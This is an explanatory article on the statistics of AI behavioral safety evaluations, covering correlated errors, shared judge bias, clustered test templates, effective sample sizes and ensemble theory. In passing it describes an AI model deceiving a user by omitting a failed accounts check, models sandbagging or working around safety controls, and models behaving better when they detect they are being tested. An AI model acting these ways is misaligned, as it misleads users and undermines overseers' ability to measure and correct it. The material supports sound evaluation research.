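# When Running More Diverse Safety Evaluations Fails to Reduce Error

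## What a set of safety evaluations is meant to measure

A behavioral safety evaluation tests how an AI model acts, for example whether it deceives a user, helps with a harmful request, or works around a restriction its operators have set. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes run their own. Both run many tests and combine the results into one judgment about the model.

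Running many different safety evaluations is meant to reduce error. The average of many imperfect measurements is usually closer to the truth than any one of them, because some err high and others low. This works only to the extent that the errors are independent, and tests of AI models often share authors, wording, scoring methods, or signs that let a model recognize a test. The value of a large set of tests therefore depends on what they have in common as well as how many there are.

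### From one scenario to a suite

Petri, an open-source testing tool, shows the usual steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in October 2025 and later handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

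A Petri test starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. Suppose the seed describes an office assistant that must reconcile a company's accounts overnight and finds that the final check fails. A language model called the auditor plays everything in the scene except the model under test. According to Anthropic, the auditor can set the system message, write the user's messages, invent software tools and their results, and roll the conversation back to try a different approach. Suppose the model under test tells the user that the accounts balance and leaves out the failed check. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and rates it from 0 to 1 on scales such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). If the judge gives 0.8 for deception, and the evaluators count anything above 0.5 as misbehavior, they record one failure for the scenario.

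That scenario is one *item*. Replacing the accounts with a pharmacy's stock count gives another item with the same plot, so the plot is a *template*. An *evaluation* is a set of items with a rule for scoring them, and its result is typically a rate, such as 3 failures in 100 items. A *suite* is a set of evaluations whose results are used to make one judgment.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, uses similar terms in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide also refers to test items and evaluations, but it calls a suite a "testing run" and notes that other people say "benchmark" where it says "evaluation". It mostly covers capability tests and leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and which make up a behavioral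 safety suite.

### Three uses of a suite

Evaluators use test suites to estimate how often a behavior occurs, to check whether it is absent, and to compare models, and errors damage each use differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released with the models in September, makes all three kinds of claim in one paragraph of its summary. It reports that certain workarounds of safety controls appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored. It also reports that monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or of overtly malicious actions, and that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on an automated audit of misaligned behavior but better than two other models. Only the comparison comes from constructed scenarios, while the other two claims come from monitoring internal use, but developers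 make all three kinds of claim from test suites too.

Any bias shifts an estimated rate by its full amount. If the judge misses half of all failures, the reported failure rate will be half the true rate.

Showing that a behavior is absent or rare takes far more data than people tend to expect. If n independent items produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A run of 4,000 items with no failures is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.075%, and supporting a claim of "below 0.01%" takes about 30,000 items with no failures. Both figures assume that the judge would have detected any failure that occurred.

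Comparisons between models tolerate more error, because an error that affects both models equally does not change their order. Suppose model A misbehaves 4% of the time and model B 2%, and the judge misses half of each model's failures. The measured rates are 2% and 1%, so the gap is smaller but A still ranks worse. Comparisons become unreliable when the error affects the models unevenly, for instance because the judge is more lenient toward one model's writing style. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce false positives more often than they should. Checking the judge against human raters did not remove the problem. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest where humans and judge agreed almost perfectly. Overall agreement can be high even when the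 remaining disagreements mostly favor one model.

### Error, and the two parts of it

The error of a set of safety evaluations can only be judged against the quantity the set is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarizes a 2026 report from the US standards agency, separates two quantities that evaluators often treat as one: how well a model does on the fixed questions of a benchmark, and how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The choice between them affects the conclusions. Among the models that NIST tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, because the second comparison also includes uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test.

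Safety evaluations require a further step, from similar test scenarios to real use. The *target quantity* of a safety suite is usually how often the model behaves badly once people are using it, and that depends on what people ask. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this step by multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by how common the relevant requests are in a collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity, roughly twice the rate. Requests involving hate or toxicity were also nearly three times as common in the conversations, so the estimated exposure was about six times as high. This rough calculation assumes that the model responds to real requests as it does to test prompts, but it shows how far a pass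 rate can be from the quantity that a release decision depends on.

*Error*, then, is the difference between what an evaluation reports and the target quantity. It has two parts. Suppose that in real use a model misleads people in 2% of relevant conversations. An evaluation of 400 items looks for this behavior, but its judge misses half of the cases, so that if the evaluators could run endless items of the same kind the result would settle at 1%. On the day, they find 3 failures in 400, or 0.75%. The total error is −1.25 percentage points:

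- *Sampling error* accounts for −0.25 points. It is the luck of these particular 400 items, and its typical size here is about half a point in either direction.
- *Bias* accounts for −1 point. It comes from the design and would be there on any other day.

With 40,000 items, the typical sampling error falls to about 0.05 percentage points, so the evaluators get a precise estimate of 1%, but the true figure is still 2%.

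### Why evaluators run many varied tests

The obvious remedy for bias in one evaluation is to run others that are built differently and hope that their biases point in different directions. Whether this works depends on how correlated their errors are. Two evaluations have correlated errors if, when one gives a result that is too low, the other is more likely to do so too. At a correlation of zero, knowing the error of one doesn't help predict the error of the other, while at a correlation of one, the two errors always rise and fall together.

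Correlated errors are easy to confuse with correlated scores. If the models that score badly on one evaluation also score badly on another, the scores correlate, but possibly only because those models really are worse. Two error-free evaluations of the same behavior would rank the models identically, so their scores would correlate even though neither had any errors.

Averaging greatly reduces error when the evaluations' errors are independent. If 40 evaluations are each typically off by 2 percentage points, in independent random directions, their average is typically off by 2 divided by the square root of 40, or about 0.3 points. If all 40 have the same error, their average is off by the same 2 points as any single evaluation. Real suites fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe where a suite falls by its effective number of evaluations, which is the number of independent evaluations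 that would give an equally steady average.

Apart from averaging, variety also helps a suite cover more of what could go wrong. A test for sycophancy, for example, provides little evidence about sabotage. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives both reasons in its guide, advising that more diverse items reduce the risk that "shared idiosyncrasies" affect results and also support broader inferences.

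Coverage and error reduction are separate benefits, and a suite can gain one without the other. If the same judge scores forty evaluations of forty different behaviors and misses lies of omission, the suite has wide coverage, but every evaluation has the same flaw. Forty teams that each build their own test of the same behavior, with their own judges, may measure it very well but learn nothing about other behaviors.

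Some suites grow without adding much new measurement or coverage. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found several that report multiple headline numbers from one testing procedure. NESSiE, for example, reports a safety score, a helpfulness score and a score for achieving both, all from the same paired cases and keyword matching. Solanke warns of "an illusion of measurement diversity". Coverage is also narrower than the number of benchmarks suggests. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for well-understood risks, mostly with predetermined triggers such as fixed lists of adversarial prompts, and only two had designs that could reveal wholly unforeseen behavior.

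### A team with forty evaluations

For example, a team might have to decide whether a model is ready for customers. The team writes four templates, one of which is the failed check in the accounts, and generates ten evaluations from each, with 100 items per evaluation. One judge model scores all 4,000 transcripts. Under the company's rule, the model passes if it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of them. The judge flags 20 (0.5%), so the model passes. If the transcripts are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to about 0.7%, well under the limit.

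Now suppose that the judge catches outright false statements but not misleading omissions, and that two-thirds of the model's deceptions are omissions. The true count is 60, or 1.5%, and the model should have failed. The judge's flaw makes all 40 evaluations undercount deception. If the team added 40 more evaluations with the same judge, the interval would narrow around 0.5%, and the team would become more confident in a wrong answer.

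The team is invented, but its setup resembles real ones. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation lists over 170 built-in seeds and a judge model that applies the same rubric to all transcripts. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a web summary of Anthropic's method, describes 2,300 sessions per model drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with one model as investigator and another as judge. This consistency is sensible for comparing models, for the reason given above, but riskier for estimating a rate. Developers don't rely on such audits alone. Anthropic also reports on monitoring of internal use, analyses of the model's internals and tests by outside parties, and devotes a section to the audit's possible blind spots.

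A *common cause* is a feature that several evaluations share and that makes their errors correlated. One example is the judge. Arawjo notes that language-model judges are known to favor longer answers, confident answers and their own output, and such a preference can affect every evaluation the judge scores. Templates are another example. If the plot with the failed check is implausible, it remains so when the bookkeeper is changed to a pharmacist. The people who write the templates are also a common cause, because they can write scenarios only for the failures they have thought of. When evaluations reuse data, one group's choices affect even more of them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks and 31.2% included items that language models had generated.

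Response format matters because a model may behave differently when it picks from a list of options than when it writes freely or operates software. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 68% of safety benchmarks relied on isolated single-turn exchanges, so they all miss failures that occur only in longer conversations.

Two further common causes are the tested model's general capability and its evaluation awareness, which is its ability to tell that it is being tested. A weak model may be unable to carry out a complicated fraud and so look honest on every test that involves one. Anthropic says that models can often work out that they are being tested from artificial details in the setup. If a model behaves better whenever it works this out, the whole suite will underestimate its misbehavior.

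### How often benchmarks report uncertainty

Published results seldom let a reader judge even the sampling error. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their sample ends in 2024 and covers language models in general, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks are about alignment. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite the 16.0% figure in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They conclude from it and related work that scores are still useful evidence, but that interpreting a score requires considering how the test was built and run.

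Yu and colleagues report that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, typically a single figure with no confidence interval. Almost all (94%) include some acknowledgement of uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. A few publish confidence intervals or repeat their runs. In official guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now tells evaluators to report standard errors or confidence intervals with their results.

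Better reporting of this kind would not have helped the team with forty evaluations. Its interval of 0.3% to 0.7% correctly described the sampling error, but the fault was in the judge. Finding such a fault requires measuring the same thing another way, for example by having people grade a sample of the transcripts. Methods for combining several evaluations are also unsettled. NIST lists how practitioners can "compare or combine the results of different AI evaluations" among its open questions.

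Independent second measurements are also scarce. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Of the 181 cases where the same metric could be compared across organizations, 94 had scores that differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of that disagreement will be sampling error, which the threshold does not account for, and some will come from differences in setup that are rarely documented. For example, 93.9% of the results were reported without the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

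## How correlated errors limit what averaging can do

Averaging forty evaluations with independent errors cuts the typical error by a factor of about six. If the errors are correlated, much of that gain disappears, and past a certain point further evaluations barely reduce the error. This follows from a short piece of algebra that survey statisticians have used since the 1960s.

### The variance of an average

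Suppose k evaluations estimate the same failure rate. Each evaluation's error has variance s², so a typical error is about s percentage points, and the errors of any two evaluations have correlation r. The covariance of those two errors, which measures how much they vary together in absolute terms, is then r·s².

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. With k evaluations there are k variances and k(k − 1) ordered pairs, so the total is k·s² + k(k − 1)·r·s². Averaging divides the sum by k, which divides its variance by k²:

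variance of the average = s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on drawing many answers from one model, proves the same result for repeated attempts at a problem. The formula can also be written as

variance of the average = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/k

Only the part divided by k shrinks as evaluations are added, so when r is positive the variance never falls below r·s². Each error can be pictured as the sum of a piece shared by all the evaluations in the suite and a piece specific to that evaluation. The specific pieces tend to cancel in the average, but the shared piece remains in full.

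Take evaluations that are each typically off by 10 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.4 between their errors:

| Number of evaluations | Standard error if independent | Standard error if r = 0.4 | Effective number if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

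When the correlation between errors is r = 0.4, averaging ten evaluations leaves a standard error of 6.8 points. Adding ninety more lowers it only to 6.4, and no number of evaluations can bring it below 6.3. With independent errors, a hundred evaluations would bring it down to 1.0. Lowering the correlation helps far more than adding evaluations. At r = 0.1, ten evaluations have a standard error of 4.4 points.

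All of this concerns errors that scatter around zero. A bias common to every test comes on top, in full.

### The effective number of evaluations

The last column of the table gives the effective number of evaluations. An average of n independent evaluations has variance s²/n, so setting this equal to the variance of the suite's average and solving for n gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

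As the number of evaluations k grows, the effective number of independent evaluations approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.4 therefore limits a suite of any size to the equivalent of 2.5 independent evaluations, and even a correlation of 0.05 limits it to 20.

A team planning a suite can calculate how many evaluations it needs to reach a given effective number, n₀. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which deals with people voting on which of two model answers is better, solves the formula for the required number of observations and gets n₀(1 − r)/(1 − n₀r). At r = 0.4, an effective number of 2 takes six evaluations and 2.4 takes thirty-six. No number of evaluations can reach 2.5, because the denominator is then zero.

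The ceiling can be very low in practice. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight language models to judge whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. They collected ten ratings per item under each of three prompts and compared the verdicts with human labels. On the part of their data with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between ratings of the same item lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Extrapolating from the formula, ten more ratings under the standard prompt would raise the effective number for the judge with the least correlated ratings only from 1.81 to 1.89, with a ceiling of 1.99.

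Asking one judge the same question again is about the least varied kind of repetition, so errors should be less correlated across different evaluations than across these reruns. The result still matters for any team that reruns its judge on each transcript and treats the verdicts as independent evidence. Zhang and Martinez calculate that this makes the standard error about 2.7 times too small at the median correlation in their data.

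### Items that share a template

The same algebra also applies to the items inside an evaluation. Items from one template tend to pass or fail together, because a model that handles one version of a plot will probably handle the next. Statisticians call such a group a cluster and measure the resemblance within clusters by the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. Anglin (2026) defines ρ in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. It is 0 if every template has the same failure rate and 1 if all the items in a template always have the same outcome.

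Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, worked out the consequences in 1965 for surveys that interview several people in each neighborhood. His *design effect* is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. For clusters of m items each, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective number of items is the actual number divided by the design effect. With 25 items per template and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 500 items give about as much information as 147 independent items.

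When clusters are large, even a tiny correlation within them can greatly widen the confidence interval. The team with forty evaluations had 4,000 items from only four templates, or 1,000 items per template. An intraclass correlation of 0.01 would give a design effect of about 11 and make the confidence interval 3.3 times as wide. The upper end of the team's 0.3% to 0.7% interval would rise to about 1.2%, above the company's 1% limit. This doesn't include the error from the flaw in the team's judge.

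Kish's formula assumes clusters of roughly equal size and one correlation throughout. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the *clustered standard error*, which needs neither assumption. For every pair of items in the same cluster, the analyst multiplies one item's deviation from the overall mean by the other's. The analyst then divides the sum of these products by n², adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error, and takes the square root. Pairs from different clusters add nothing, because the method treats clusters as independent. When items in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

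Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, calculated both kinds of standard error for the company's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM presents each math problem in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 0.5 |
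| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 0.1 |

The last column applies Kish's formula to Miller's ratios, and is approximate because passages have different numbers of questions. By the same calculation, DROP's 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones, and RACE-H's 3,498 to about 2,900. RACE-H therefore gives a more precise score relative to how much scores vary across its questions, even though it has far fewer questions.

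None of these is a safety test, and their clusters are passages or problems rather than templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about repairing industrial equipment, is closer in construction to a safety suite built from templates. It contains 6,690 multiple-choice questions generated from 118 expert-written rules, and the paper estimates an effective number of questions of about 130, barely more than one per rule. With so few effective questions, the benchmark could not separate the top three models, whose scores were within one point of each other. Safety suites that generate items from a few plots could have a similar problem, though its severity depends on how much the items from one plot differ.

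Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Sampling six answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by five-ninths, and further resampling can't cut it by more than two-thirds in total. The intraclass correlation in this case is one-third, so unlimited answers to one question reduce the variance only as much as three uncorrelated answers would.

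Correlation can help when comparing two models. Models that answer the same items tend to do poorly on the same ones, and subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes much of that shared variation. Miller therefore recommends comparing models item by item. If the two models' item scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference relative to treating the scores as independent. So a suite can rank two models fairly precisely while leaving wide uncertainty about how often either one fails.

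### What clustering does to a clean result

Clustering distorts a clean result, in which the model passes every prompt, more than it distorts an ordinary average. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time. If 500 prompts are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so a clean result would be strong evidence against a failure rate that high.

Now suppose the 500 prompts come from 20 templates of 25 prompts each, and all the prompts in a template have the same outcome. If the model fails on 1% of templates, the chance that all 500 prompts pass is 0.99 to the power 20, or 82%. Passing all 500 would provide only as much evidence as passing 20 independent prompts. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 14%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent prompts.

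Real templates lie somewhere between these extremes. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) warns that calculating the effective number of prompts and then treating those prompts as independent is only a first approximation, and recommends a *beta-binomial* model instead. In this model, each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). Given that rate, the prompts in the template pass or fail independently. The more the rates differ between templates, the higher the intraclass correlation.

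For 20 templates of 25 prompts and an overall failure rate of 1%, the two methods give quite different chances of a clean result:

| Intraclass correlation | Effective number of prompts | Chance of a clean result, using the effective number | Chance of a clean result, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 147 | 23% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 68% | 47% |
| 1 | 20 | 82% | 82% |

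The effective number gives the correct variance of the average. But the chance of seeing no failures depends on the whole shape of the distribution, and using the effective number to estimate it overstates the effect of moderate correlations in this example. Under both methods, any positive correlation makes a clean result more likely for a model that does fail, as Kaur points out.

There is some evidence that beta-binomial models work better in practice. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small evaluations with clustered questions and checked how often each type of interval contained the true value. Ordinary intervals and intervals based on clustered standard errors contained it too rarely. Only a Bayesian method with a beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. The test favored this method, because the simulated data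 came from the model it assumes.

Zhang and Martinez ran a harder test, using real judges. Without using the human labels, they estimated how often each judge accepted a wrong answer, then checked the estimates against those labels. Intervals from a model that treats ratings as independent contained the correct value in none of 42 settings. Intervals from a beta-binomial model, which accounts for correlation, were meant to contain it 95% of the time. They did so in about 90% of settings on the balanced data but only 57% on a more difficult set. Most of those misses came from judges that accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Modeling the correlation clearly helped, but not enough to make the intervals reliable for those judges.

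### What a red-team null result can support

Kaur mainly studies null results in red teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful behavior and find none. How much a null result shows depends on how rare the behavior might be. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 independent prompts without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Kaur examined eight public evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven are large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but none can rule out 0.1%.

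Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between two candidate failure rates. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model passes all 520, the odds favoring a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% increase by a factor of about 14, while the odds favoring 0.05% over 0.1% increase by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size give useful evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, and that developers need other kinds of evidence for the rarest.

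All these calculations, including the encouraging ones, assume that the prompts are independent. If 520 prompts came from 20 templates with identical outcomes inside each, a result with no failures would favor a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 1.1 instead of 14. Kaur also assumes the failure rates rather than measuring them, and the eight suites do not all measure the same thing. XSTest, for example, includes harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too much.

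The definition of a trial matters as much as the number of trials. In a fixed benchmark, Kaur counts each prompt as a trial, subject to clustering. When an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each to the last reply, the whole campaign is one trial, and repeating it means starting again with a different person or random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate their evidence by counting each message as a trial. Similarly, several attempts that an automated auditor such as Petri's makes by rolling back one conversation do not seem to be separate trials.

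Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how hard it can be to recover the right figure from a published result. The card reports that on 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. If that means four prompts out of 328, the rate is 1.2%, and Kaur calculates a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The rate per response is more useful for a release decision because users receive responses, but it can't be calculated from the card, which does not give the number of harmful responses.

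If each flagged prompt had at least one harmful response, the total is between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. The card says that in one flagged case the harmful behavior appeared in about half of the samples, whereas a typical prompt produced no harmful responses. Whether a response was harmful therefore depended heavily on the prompt. An ordinary confidence interval treats all 1,640 responses as independent, so it would have been wrong even if the number of harmful responses were known.

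Kaur found the same gap in nine documents from frontier developers. Only one result gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials, and no result included the information about dependence needed to interpret it. Kaur asks developers to publish the number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt, the intraclass correlation or an upper limit on it, and an interval that accounts for the clustering. This would take little effort, because developers already have most of the data.

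### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes that every pair of evaluations has the same correlation. If the correlations differ but the variances are equal, the formula is still correct for an existing suite when r is the average correlation over all pairs. But it doesn't reliably predict the effect of adding evaluations, because that depends on which ones are added.

Suppose forty evaluations come from four templates, ten from each, with error correlations of 0.8 within a template and 0.1 between templates. Their effective number is about 3.6. Adding forty more from the same four templates leaves it at 3.6, while adding forty from four new templates raises it to 5.3. Using the original suite's average correlation, about 0.26, gives a ceiling of 3.8, which is too high for the old templates and too low for new ones. Real suites also share judges, authors and formats, so a single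 correlation rarely describes all of their dependence.

Estimating the correlation is harder still with only a few clusters. According to *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and a common rule of thumb calls for about 50. Anglin simulated classifiers tested on texts by a few people, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals that used only the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time. Also correcting for the number of people raised this to 94.7%. This correction replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution to account for uncertainty in the estimated variance.

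The correction is small with 20 clusters but large with four. The team with four templates would have to use a multiplier of 3.18, so its interval would reach about 1.7% even with an intraclass correlation of only 0.01. Anglin's success with effective sample sizes also may not carry over to rare failures. The simulated classifiers were wrong about 10% of the time, but safety suites often look for failure rates of 1% or below, and the shortcut did poorly at such rates in the example of the 20 templates.

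If a model passes every test, evaluators can't estimate the intraclass correlation from the results. Every score equals the mean, so the ordinary and clustered standard errors are both zero, and the data contain no information about whether failures would have come in groups. Evaluators have to take the correlation from somewhere else, such as an earlier model that failed on some of the same templates, or assume a high value to be safe.

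Finally, r has no meaning until the evaluators say which other tests they could have run. Running forty evaluations on one model gives only one error for each, and r describes how those errors would vary together if the team built the suite again and again, so it depends on what would stay fixed each time. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. Anglin asks whether the available texts are a sample of those the classifier will be used on, or all of them. If a company will use a model only for the four tasks in its four templates, differences between the templates add no sampling error, and the company need not treat them as clusters. If the templates stand for office work in general, it must treat them as clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite work by the economist Alberto Abadie and others showing that the need for clustered standard errors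 depends on how the sample was drawn, as well as on whether the data are correlated.

The choice of population also determines whether a judge's leniency counts as bias or adds to r. If every possible suite would use the same judge, its leniency never varies, so it is a bias and doesn't affect r. If other suites could have used other judges, leniency varies between suites and shifts all the evaluations within a suite in the same direction, which raises r. A team can therefore report a higher effective number by defining its population more narrowly, without changing any tests.

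## Shared bias and the meaning of diversity in ensemble theory

The formulas for correlated errors describe how much a suite's average varies, but they leave out any bias that all the evaluations share. Ensemble theory, the part of machine learning that studies how to combine several predictors into one, covers both. For example, an ensemble might estimate the price of a house by averaging the estimates of thirty decision trees. An evaluation suite is also an ensemble if we treat each evaluation as a predictor of the target quantity. If an evaluation measures a 3% failure rate, it predicts that the model will fail 3% of the time in real use.

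### The ambiguity identity

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed exactly how the error of an average depends on disagreement:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The *spread* is the average squared distance of the individual predictions from their mean. Krogh and Vedelsby called it "ambiguity", and later writers often call it "diversity".

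The proof splits each evaluation's error into two differences, one between its reading and the suite's average and one between that average and the truth. When we square the sum of these differences and average it over the suite, the cross term vanishes because the readings' differences from their average add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the spread plus the squared error of the average.

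Since the spread is never negative, the average does at least as well as its members do on average. It is tempting to go further and conclude that more disagreement makes the average more accurate. Three small suites, all measuring a model whose true failure rate is 10%, show why this doesn't follow:

| Suite | Readings (%) | Average (%) | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
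|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 49.7 | 0.7 | 49 |
| Scattered | 0, 3, 6 | 3 | 55 | 6 | 49 |
| Straddling | 2, 8, 20 | 10 | 56 | 56 | 0 |

The scattered suite has nine times the spread of the tight suite, but its average is just as wrong because its individual errors grew by exactly as much as its spread. The straddling suite has the worst individual readings, but its average is exactly right because two readings that are too low offset one that is too high.

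Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, use the term *bracketing* for estimates that fall on different sides of the truth. In both the tight and scattered suites, the readings are off by 7 percentage points on average, and so is each suite's mean, so averaging did not reduce the error. In the straddling suite, the readings are off by 6.7 points on average, but their mean has no error. Spread reduces the error in percentage points only when the readings bracket the truth.

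Without bracketing, averaging still reduces squared error a little, but only because squaring gives large misses more weight. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to AI models' forecasts of yes-or-no questions. The outcome counts as 0 or 1, so all the forecasts for a question err in the same direction. Averaging them reduces squared error, but the average forecast is no closer to the outcome than the individual forecasts are on average.

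The same misreading of the identity has also appeared outside machine learning. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes the social scientist Scott Page for arguing that large diversity implies small error. The average squared error can't be smaller than the spread, so a very diverse group must also have large individual errors.

As Krogh and Vedelsby point out, evaluators can calculate the spread without knowing the true failure rate, but they can't calculate the other two terms. A large spread means the individual errors are large, since their average must be at least as large as the spread, but the errors can also be large when the spread is small. If the true rate were 3%, the tight suite would have the same readings and the same spread, and its average would be exactly right.

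### Bias, variance and covariance

The identity describes one finished set of readings. Ueda and Nakano worked out in 1996 what to expect if the whole ensemble were built again and again. In the version given by Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, the result for k evaluations is

expected squared error of the average = (average bias)² + (average variance)/k + (1 − 1/k) × (average covariance)

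An evaluation's bias here is how far its long-run mean reading is from the truth. The last two terms describe how readings vary around their long-run means each time the evaluations are rebuilt. If all the variances are equal and all the correlations are equal, these two terms add up to the variance of an average from the previous section, including its floor. Brown and colleagues note that an equivalent formula appears in Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios.

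Suppose three evaluations each have a bias of −7 points and a standard deviation of 3, and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.4. Averaging them gives squared bias, variance and covariance terms of 49, 3 and 2.4, for a typical error of 7.4 points. Averaging a thousand such evaluations would reduce the error to 7.3, and removing all variance would reduce it to 7.

The bias term is the square of the *average* bias, so opposite biases cancel before the squaring. Combining evaluations can therefore reduce bias only if they are built in different ways. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove that if all members of an ensemble come from the same family, such as one network design trained on different samples, combining them leaves the bias unchanged. If the members come from different families, the squared bias of the average equals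 the average squared bias minus the spread among the members' long-run means. Evaluations that share a judge and a template are close to being one family.

Brown and colleagues also explain why the scattered suite gained nothing. The average squared error and the spread both include the average variance plus the spread among the long-run means. Anything that increases this sum raises both by the same amount, so the increase cancels when the spread is subtracted from the average squared error. If the readings in the table are long-run means, going from the tight suite to the scattered one adds 5.3 to each.

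### One common cause, described as bias or as correlation

As the previous section explained, whether a judge's leniency counts as bias or as correlation depends on which other suites the team could have built, but the two descriptions give the same total error. Each evaluation's error is c + e, where c comes from the shared judge and e is specific to the evaluation and independent across evaluations. Across all the judges the team might have used, c has mean zero and variance τ². The variance of e is σ².

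If each imagined rebuilding of the suite uses a new judge, the suite has no bias on average. The errors of any two evaluations have a correlation of τ²/(τ² + σ²), and the expected squared error of the average is τ² + σ²/k. If the judge stays the same, only the specific errors vary, so the evaluations' errors are uncorrelated. The bias is then c, and the expected squared error is c² + σ²/k. Averaged over all possible judges, c² equals τ², so the two expected squared errors agree on average. In both cases, adding evaluations reduces only the σ²/k term.

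For example, if τ = 6 points and σ = 2 points, the correlation is 0.9. Once a team has chosen a judge with c = −7 points, the team's errors are uncorrelated and have a bias of −7 points.

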